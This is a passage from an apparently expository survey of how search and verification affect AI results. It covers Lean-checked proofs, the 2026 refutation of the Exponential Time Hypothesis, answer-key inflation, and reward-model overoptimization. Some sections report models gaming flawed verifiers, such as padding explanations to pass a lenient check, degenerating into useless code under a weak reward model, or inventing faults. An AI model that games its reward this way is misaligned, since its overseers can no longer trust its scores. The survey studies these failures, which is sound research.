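| 50 days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the two harder sets, each tenfold increase in computing added roughly four to six percentage points, from the first row to the last. That is a lot of computing for each point, but the voting and reward-model results were flat, and the gain here consists entirely of problems with finished proofs.

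Even with a perfect check, some subjects are harder than others. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory, 72.6% in algebra and only 20.3% in combinatorics. Lean is equally strict in all three, so the difference comes from what the system managed to generate.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry after two to three days of computing on each, and a companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, and the operators knew this because no proof had passed the checker.

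### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

By late 2026 such systems were settling open questions. One question concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it.

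On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the exponent in the running time grows like n · log log n / √(log n). The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constants left out, the ratio is about 1.05 at a thousand variables and 0.75 at 2^64 variables.

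Anthropic also reported a refutation. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. People then helped with the presentation. The result has a formal proof in Lean.

Even a Lean proof leaves open whether the algorithm is useful. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version with the announced running time tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so nobody will solve 3-SAT any faster because of the algorithm. The proof also leaves open why the theorem is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as raw research data and reports asking outside experts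 to organize groups to study them. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) pointed to an even simpler one.

The refutation is a single success, so it doesn't show how often search succeeds. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems that August, Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Lean can verify each success, but calculating coverage, the share of attempted problems that were solved, also requires knowing the number of failures.

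### Why an answer key inflates the score

The main caveat to search figures in mathematics is that there is no answer key outside benchmarks. AlphaProof solves 58.3% of the Olympiad problems, and a user who supplied the same formal statements would receive those proofs. Llama-3 covers 98.4% of the MATH problems, but a user would receive right answers to about 41%, because the higher figure assumes a perfect selector that exists only inside the benchmark. Both the 58.3% and the 98.4% might appear as pass@N in a results table.

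Four of the 2024 Olympiad problems show how a proof checker can replace an answer key. They required finding an answer, such as all functions with some property, before proving it. Hubert and colleagues used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to generate hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved the vast majority and isolated the right ones for a full proof attempt. It could do this without being told which answer was right because each candidate became a formal statement that Lean could help refute.

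*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. The model answers a problem several times, a vote picks the most common answer, and a Lean-based pipeline tries to certify it. Only attempts that gave a certified answer earn the full reward. The trained models matched the first-attempt accuracy of models trained with the true answers. However, the method withholds credit from the most common answer whenever the pipeline fails to certify it. This sometimes penalizes a right answer, because the translation into Lean or the search for a proof can fail.

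Lean isn't equally convenient in every part of mathematics either. Another system handled Olympiad geometry in place of AlphaProof because Lean's main library did not support geometry well enough. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes formalizing a classic theorem in the theory of computation, about randomized algorithms, whose proof comes down to a single formula. Claude had little trouble with the clever part, but it was tedious to prove that a computer can combine some strings of bits quickly, a step so obvious that the blog's earlier write-up had skipped it. Before the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a much deeper result in the same area, so the obstacle seems to be labour, and AI systems can now supply a great deal of it.

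### Proving the wrong statement

Someone still has to write the statement that Lean checks, and that statement can be wrong. The Xena blog gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, which makes it false because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

A system that tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, as AlphaProof did in training, would find this counterexample almost immediately, exposing the mistake. Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous because the search appears to succeed, and the problem grows as the intended theorem gets harder. Suppose a model translates a hard problem into Lean many times, and 95% of the translations are faithful while the other 5% are accidentally trivial. If the prover succeeds on 1% of the faithful versions and all of the trivial ones, only about 16% of the proofs that Lean accepts are proofs of the intended theorem. Although Lean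 checks every proof correctly, the translator and Lean together act as a fuzzy verifier and have the same ceiling as any other.

AlphaProof's training set has some 80 formal statements for each original problem, and surely contains many bad translations. These did little harm in training, since proving a mistranslated statement is still practice at proving. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on statements that people had formalized by hand, and they used a corrected version of miniF2F. They warn that other systems' scores on miniF2F may come from different versions of the benchmark.

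An outside check by Szeider found that the formal statement OpenAI reported as verified for the Exponential Time Hypothesis correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but the announced running time is supported only by the written proof. In Anthropic's case, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper as saying that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Readers who trust the printed proof because of the Lean check are therefore also relying on a fuzzy verifier. This is less worrying when experts can read the formal statement themselves than when it depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

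A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points to work by Alexander Bastounis and co-authors that argues that such a mismatch exists. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the Lean proof does not support the written argument that people read.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

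Answer keys have a different weakness, in that they accept faulty solutions that reach the right answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with matching answers and found six that were faulty. All six came from problems that the model got right in fewer than three-quarters of its attempts, while the 30 solutions they read to easier problems were sound. Large searches add coverage mainly on problems where right answers are rare, and matching answers to those problems deserve the most suspicion.

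With that many attempts, a model could find correct answers by guessing. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would cover about 63% of the problems with 1,000 attempts and practically all of them with 10,000. MATH answers are more varied, but many are short. It is hard to believe that Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right about once in 370 attempts, worked out solutions to the 57% of MATH problems it got right. Models from the same family solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, and those problems have no short answers to guess. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training, and both explanations could be true.

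*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) checked the reasoning behind answers from several open models that matched the reference. It found flawed solutions across models, datasets and sampling methods, and drawing more samples did not eliminate them. Coverage was especially prone to this error because one lucky attempt is enough to count a problem as solved. The most that search could achieve was therefore well below what automatic grading suggested.

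Other researchers had people grade whole proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%, although leading models were then doing very well in competitions graded by final answer. That contrast overstates the effect of grading, because Olympiad problems are also harder. The Open Proof Corpus (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs graded by people, allows a fairer comparison of final answers and proofs on the same problems. Models produced valid proofs less often than correct final answers, and the gap was larger for some models than for others, so a ranking by final answers can put first a model that is not the best at writing proofs.

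These grades are now badly out of date as a measure of ability. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary prose, enough for a gold medal. The First Proof challenge then posed ten research-level problems from specialized fields, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness there is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists open problems solved in August 2026, including a longstanding conjecture of Alain Connes that was disproved. In September, Quanta Magazine reported, 10,000 AI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and Lean checked the result.

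The later results avoid the weakness of answer keys because Lean checks the argument itself. Expert readers or models trained to grade proofs must still check proofs that exist only in prose, and a matching final answer gives them only weak evidence that a proof is correct.

### What a large pool is worth without a checker

For essays, plans or research ideas, the most useful finding here is that a model's first attempt can be much worse than the best it can produce. That probably holds outside mathematics too, although the size of the effect will vary. It varied greatly even within mathematics, as AlphaProof's results in algebra and combinatorics show, and results from the Pythia models show that it can be zero.

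The gains from selection depend on the checker and don't transfer to open-ended work in the same way. Even majority voting, the weakest selector in these experiments, needs answers that can match exactly, as when two solutions both end in 400. No two research proposals will be identical, so someone would first have to decide which ones count as the same. Lean also doesn't help with choosing what to prove. Hubert and colleagues describe mathematical taste, the sense of which results are interesting or beautiful, as an open research question.

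At the 2024 Olympiad, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof could discard the wrong ones because each was a precise claim that a proof could refute. If Gemini had instead generated hundreds of plans for reducing a hospital's waiting times, the pool might well have contained an excellent one, but no proof could have refuted the bad ones, and finding out that a plan was bad might have taken a year of trying it.

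## Experiments that replace an exact checker with a weaker one

Researchers can avoid most of the labeling work by picking a task where an exact check takes little compute and withholding that check from the search. They use a weaker verifier to choose among the attempts, then run the exact check to measure how good those choices were and how much better an exact checker would have done.

### A trained verifier that stopped helping

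Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions, had it write 100 for each training problem, and marked each one by whether its final answer matched the key. They then trained a second model on these marks to estimate the chance that a solution was right. On test problems, this verifier scored the candidate solutions without the key and picked the one with the highest score (best-of-N).

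With 100 candidates per problem, the verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. For models with 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspect that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work. Such cues may be enough to sort typical solutions but not the rare ones that only a large search finds.

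### A reward model in place of people

When quality is a matter of preference, there is no answer key, and collecting enough human judgments to trace a whole curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model compared pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. A language model then generated new answers, a proxy selected one, and the gold model scored it.

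They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the distribution of all answers. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. If d is its square root, the gold score of the chosen answer, counted from the average answer, follows

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with searches of up to 60,000.

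The formula implies a very slow decline, because d grows so slowly with N. Suppose the gold score peaks at 1,000 candidates:

| Candidates | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 74% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 91% |

On this curve, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning, which trains the generator on the proxy score, can change the generator much more because each step starts from the model the previous step altered. Its gold score followed a different curve, d(α − β ln d).

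Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, which made the peak for one size predictable from the others. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mild evidence that better generators don't exploit a fixed verifier more, though the comparison covered only two generator sizes.

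*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula accounts for how much comparison data the proxy learned from and fits the results closely (R² of 97 to 99%).

In both studies the gold standard is itself a reward model. If it shares a weakness with the proxy, such as scoring long answers too highly, answers that exploit the weakness still count as good. The measured decline could therefore be smaller than the one people would notice.

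### Unit tests that let bugs through

Programming offers a firmer standard. Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used two sets of tests for the same tasks. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, as the verifier and the much more thorough tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as ground truth. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

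Weaker models had a larger share of their passing programs fail the thorough tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code. But under the ceiling formula, a model that is rarely right would show the same pattern even if its bugs were no harder to detect than a stronger model's. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

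They then added a penalty for errors. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost between zero and eight points, and a search that found nothing scored zero. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

A simplified version of their results for Llama 3.1 8B shows how the best limit can be so low. In this version, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them on 87% of attempts. The rest are hard and it solves them on 13%. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If an error costs one point, the average value of each further attempt on the tasks still open is:

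| Attempt | Easy tasks among those still open | Average points gained |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | +0.45 |
| Second | 17% | +0.07 |
| Third | 3% | −0.06 |

The search should stop after two attempts, when nearly all the remaining tasks are hard. If an error subtracts ten points, even the first attempt lowers the expected score.

The best limit on the number of attempts was often, but not always, below ten. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs grew slowly with the number of attempts, so far longer searches were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this difference. The harm done by an error is also an assumption, and it would be small for a team that reviews all code before using it. The wrong programs also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than the correct ones did.

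### Good solutions dropped halfway

A verifier that guides a search can do harm before any answer is finished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. At each step, the generator produced eight continuations of every partial solution, and the verifier kept the best-scoring eighth. The comparison measured coverage, so the choice of a final answer did not affect the results.

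Search guided by a process reward model solved over 20 percentage points more of the GSM8K problems than plain sampling when each method produced one complete solution per problem. Plain sampling had overtaken guided search by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, with a verifier that estimates whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, plain sampling caught up at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Guided search fell behind even though it generated roughly eight times as much text per complete solution.

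The loss was greatest on the hardest problems, where people would most want guidance. With one of the generators and 32 solutions, guided search trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap on that level grew to 33 points. Yu and colleagues traced 77 to 89% of the failed searches to a step at which the verifier dropped every partial solution that could still have succeeded.

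A final proof check can't recover a solution that the search has already dropped. This simpler search never returns to a neglected branch, though tree searches like AlphaProof's can. The verifiers were also small, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger ones or more training data would close the gap.

### Reward models on hard problems

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) replayed stored attempts by Llama-3.1-8B on problems that it solved in fewer than 30% of its attempts, along with the scores that several reward models had given those attempts. The budget averaged two attempts per problem, and work on a problem ended once an answer was accepted. Each reward model's threshold let through about 5% of wrong answers.

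| Hard problems from | Verifier | Problems solved | Problems closed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Perfect | 25.6% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen process reward model | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| MATH-500 | InternLM2 reward model | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| GPQA | Perfect | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Qwen process reward model | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| GPQA | ArmorRM | 1.0% | 7.8% |

The Qwen model accepted 54% of the right answers on MATH-500 but only 3% on GPQA's science questions, where it was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. About one in ten of the GPQA answers it accepted was right, no better than a random attempt. None of the nine reward models that Bae screened on hard GPQA problems could distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

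Bae mainly studies how to divide attempts between problems. With a perfect verifier, favouring problems that a related model had solved in the past added 2.5 percentage points on MATH-500 over taking the problems in turn. With the Qwen model, it added 1.1 to 1.7 points. The finding that a strong reward model keeps "about half of the gain" refers to this improvement, not to the whole benefit of search. In simulations with 16 attempts per problem, the method kept an advantage when the verifier rejected 20% of right answers, but the advantage almost vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong ones.

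### Slower gains, a plateau or a decline

Reddy and Karmakar produced all three outcomes with nearly the same set-up. A hidden program applies a few simple operations, such as doubling or squaring, to numbers, and the search has to find a program that does the same. Running a candidate shows exactly how many test points it gets right. The learned verifiers predict this score from features of the program's text, without running it.

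The first experiment had six operations and about 46,000 possible programs. Selecting by execution raised the average score from 0.08 to 0.83 with 2,048 candidates. Selecting with a simple learned verifier, which counted operations and adjacent pairs, helped up to about 512 candidates. With more candidates, the average score fell, reaching 0.10 at 2,048, though the verifier's own scores for its choices kept rising.

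The second experiment had ten operations and about ten billion possible programs. Before running it, Reddy and Karmakar registered ten predictions, of which five held, one held in part and three failed. One failed prediction was that the simple verifier would again cause a decline. Its score instead levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other two failures concerned the simple correlation formulas, which were poor guides to real budgets and real verifiers.

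The tenth prediction was that a stronger verifier's score would also decline, but the registered test was faulty. It compared the final score with the highest of 13 noisy measurements, which would suggest a decline even if the underlying score rose steadily. In a sounder analysis, the stronger verifier's score rose throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357. The verifier still wasted a growing share of the search, and at 4,096 candidates it achieved 59% of what execution would have.

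Which of these outcomes occurs depends first on whether the verifier's scores still separate good candidates from bad ones among those it ranks highest. The stronger verifier's scores did, so its gains only slowed. In the larger space, the simple verifier's scores had stopped providing useful information by 256 candidates, so adding more did not help.

A decline also requires outputs that the verifier badly overrates and a search large enough to find them. The 2,048 draws in the small space sample a meaningful fraction of all programs, while the 4,096 draws in the large space sample only a tiny fraction. This may be why the same kind of verifier caused a decline in the small space and a plateau in the large one. If so, a larger search could turn the plateau into a decline. Reddy and Karmakar leave open whether the stronger verifier would eventually fail as well.

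The effect of resampling also depends on the form of the verdict. A verifier that only accepts or rejects does not rank the answers it accepts, so on any single problem the performance of resampling approaches a ceiling and stays there. Performance fell in the unit-test experiment because the scoring penalized errors.

Language models judging code showed the milder patterns. In experiments with up to 32 candidates per MBPP problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs and also judged them without running them. Its choices achieved 84% of the value that selecting with real tests would have achieved when there were 2 candidates, and 73% when there were 32. For the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance. Haiku seemed to lose most on the hardest third of the problems, though the evidence for this was borderline.

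These judges made mistakes even when the code wasn't written to deceive them. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, on 13% of the problems where ordinary attempts differed in quality, the weaker judge gave a score of 0.8 or higher to at least one program that passed at most a fifth of the tests. They also asked a model to write subtly faulty code, but most of it worked, so this part of the experiment provided little evidence about deception.

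### Selecting with a faulty verifier and training on it

Developers often use the same verifier to choose among outputs and to train the generator. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared the two uses on GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter model. In one version, the verifier checked answers exactly, but Hou reversed its verdicts at random at a chosen rate. In another, it checked only whether the response had the required format.

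| Verifier | Accuracy with best-of-32 | Share of the training gain kept, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% reversed | 29% | 61%, 83% (on a different test set) |
| 50% reversed | 21% | not tested |
| Format only | 21% | 30%, 16% |

A single attempt was right 21% of the time, and a majority vote, which needs no verifier, was right 46% of the time. With 30% of the verifier's verdicts reversed, selection did worse than the majority vote. Even with 10% reversed, if 2 of 32 attempts at a problem are right, the verifier accepts on average 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones.

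Random errors do less harm in training because it averages over thousands of attempts. With 10% of verdicts reversed, right answers get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so the model still learns which to prefer. The format check's errors are systematic, so they don't average out. The model trained on it used the right format 97% of the time but learned little arithmetic. The numbers are rough because Hou had only one training run with the exact verifier for comparison, but the contrast between random and systematic errors is large.

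Learned verifiers tend to make systematic errors, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds. In its task, rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model must explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can compute exactly which features mattered and penalize explanations that omit any of them or add others.

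They trained the model with this exact score and with seven degraded versions of it. The true score before training was 0.73. Where the table shows two figures for one setting, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant additions | 0.67, 0.64 |
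| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant additions | 0.69 |
| Noisy reading, 5% | Randomly misreads which features the model named | 0.82 |
| Noisy reading, 15% | The same, more often | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Noisy reading, 30% | The same, more often still | 0.64 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.88, 0.84 |
| LLM judge | Reads the explanation with a language model | 0.87 |

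The sufficiency check tests only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that names nearly every feature always passes. The model learned to do this, in one case listing eight features when only three mattered. The outcome-only check failed because almost every answer soon got the decision right and earned full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. The outdated rules and the LLM judge gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and they did no measurable harm.

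Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training by testing the verifiers on prepared explanations. They counted how often a verifier picked the worse of two explanations, which is also how often best-of-two would choose wrongly on such pairs. The rate was 50% for the outcome-only check, 21% for sufficiency and 9% for the LLM judge. Whether a verifier was too lenient or too strict overall also mattered, because a lenient one can reward a bad habit that the model can learn.

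When the researchers repeated the work with different software and models, the sufficiency check did harm in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. An advance test of this kind seems useful for detecting a risk of harm, but not for predicting its size.

Training can also amplify a verifier's errors much more than selection does. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small model to write programs, using a fixed reward model that had learned from 1,600 test results. The reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true score, measured by running the tests, peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the model began writing tiny, useless fragments. This was a single run with a deliberately weak reward model.

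### What computable truth leaves out

In every one of these tasks, a program could compute the ground truth, which it can't do for research proposals or persuasive essays. The experiments therefore show that the three outcomes happen and give some idea of why, but the turning points are specific to the verifiers and tasks tested. They give no estimate of how many candidates a panel of grant reviewers could consider before it started choosing worse proposals. Gao and colleagues came closest to open-ended work by using everyday instructions, but they had to use a model as the gold standard.

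Most of the models were also small (one to eight billion parameters). In several of the experiments, losses were smaller with larger or stronger verifiers, so these results may overstate the losses with the best current verifiers on the same tasks. But people give stronger models harder work, where the comparison is difficult to make. When Reddy and Karmakar tested the Claude judges, they had to set aside half of the MBPP problems and 89% of the HumanEval problems because every candidate scored the same, usually by being correct.

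To test a strong verifier, researchers need problems that strong generators often get wrong but that a program can still check. Formal mathematics has such problems, but a verifier that does well on them may not do well in other subjects. The Qwen reward model was useful on competition mathematics but no better than chance on hard science questions, though both sets of questions had definite answers.

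## Experiments on making learned verifiers more reliable

Most of the verifiers in those experiments were small models that scored each answer once. Researchers have had much better results by checking each answer more times, using more judges or improving the training data. The reward models Bae tested were close to chance on hard GPQA problems, but a weighted combination of 33 verifiers raised a generator's accuracy on GPQA from 43% to 72%.

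### Checking every answer many times

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, use one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to both write answers and check them. The model writes 200 answers to a question and checks each one up to 50 times in separate conversations. In each check, it rewrites the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. An answer's score is its share of yes verdicts. If the top three answers score within five points of each other but disagree, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair, focusing on where they differ, and the system returns the answer with the most wins.

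| Problems | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Repeated checking | At least one of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench reasoning puzzles (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

These are single runs, and 15 AIME questions are very few. Still, one of the questions shows how checking can succeed where voting fails. Of the 200 answers to it, 124 were 1 and only one was the correct 601. The correct solution scored 98%, and the highest-scoring wrong one scored 76%.

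Zhao and colleagues studied questions that a majority vote got wrong but that had at least one right answer in the pool. The verifier's accuracy rose as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that it could wrongly accept. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to contain a right answer with a clear, rigorous argument, which is easier to verify. This is the favourable case in the ROC analysis, where the best right answers outscore the best wrong ones. It may depend on the subject, since clear writing is better evidence of correctness in a proof than in a business plan.

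The details of the checking also matter. Without the pairwise comparisons, the method solved 457 MATH problems, fewer than the majority vote. Asking a model whether a solution is right worked badly at the time. GPT-4o recognized 31% of the wrong solutions left over from these experiments, and o1-preview recognized 69%. The full procedure would cost about $650 per question. Discarding weak candidates early reduced this to $200, and using a smaller model for the checks reduced it to $12.

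### Many narrow judges

A model that checks an answer several times can make the same mistake each time. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, tried a panel of varied judges instead. They wrote 20 judging prompts for two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. One judge might check the mathematics step by step while another checks only the units. For each subject, they kept the judges that worked best together on a validation set with known answers. Each judge approves or rejects every candidate answer, and the system returns the one with the most approvals.

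The panel raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 53% to 69% with 256 answers per problem, while majority voting and a reward model levelled off at around 61%. But with 16 answers per problem from GPT-4o, the reward model reached 80.7% on MATH and the panel only 76.3%. A mixed panel beat repeated calls to its best member in seven of eight comparisons, though the test sets had only 100 to 300 questions.

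Narrow judges are also prone to approving wrong solutions when their check doesn't apply. In one example, the judge responsible for unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem contained no units. An answer can also pass every narrow check and still fail at something no judge covers. This is a greater danger for an essay or a plan than for a calculation.

Verifiers can still make the same errors when given different prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

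### Weighting judges by estimated accuracy

A simple vote also gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that estimates each judge's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others.

Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. This calculation needs no answer key. Weaver allows a verifier's accuracy to differ between right and wrong answers, so it also needs an estimate of how often the generator is right, which it gets from labels on 1% of the questions. Weaver converts each score into a yes or no, drops the least useful verifiers,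 and combines the remaining verdicts into a probability that the answer is right.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 reward models and LLM judges to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested a self-verification method like Zhao and colleagues' and the panel of narrow judges:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
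| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Panel of narrow judges | 81.3% | 47.8% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| At least one answer right | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between majority voting and coverage on all four benchmarks. This is perhaps the best evidence that a collection of fuzzy verifiers can be good enough for a large search. The other two methods did no better than majority voting overall, so the gains first reported for them may depend on the model and the set-up. Weaver had trouble on AIMO 2024, a harder mathematics set where right answers were rare.

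Its calculation also assumes that, once we know whether an answer is right, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C are copies of a single model that is right 60% of the time. B and C agree on everything, and each agrees with A on 58% of answers. The calculation would rate the copies as 100% accurate and A as 58% accurate. Real judges are not exact copies, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Judges with the same taste in essays could mislead the method in the same way.

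### Finding faults in written proofs

A written proof has no final answer to check against an answer key, so it is a better test of what a learned verifier can do without one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score.

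In this training, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports, and trained a second verifier to judge whether the reported faults were real. Adding the second verifier's judgment to the reward raised the average quality of the reports, as rated by the second verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the first verifier's scores for the proofs less accurate.

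They next trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier scored highly and to assess its own proofs honestly. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The verifier read each new proof many times, and the second verifier checked its objections. A proof got a low label if the second verifier confirmed enough objections, and full marks if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced expert labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert opinion.

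For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times. It rewrites the most promising ones to address the objections, for up to 16 rounds, and stops if a proof passes all 64 checks. If each check has only a 5% chance of detecting an error, 64 independent checks have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. But this rule works only if the verifier rarely reports errors that don't exist. With a 1% chance of a false objection per check, nearly half of correct proofs would fail at least one check, and with a 10% chance almost none would pass.

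Experts graded the final proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks. When the system did not fully solve a problem, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

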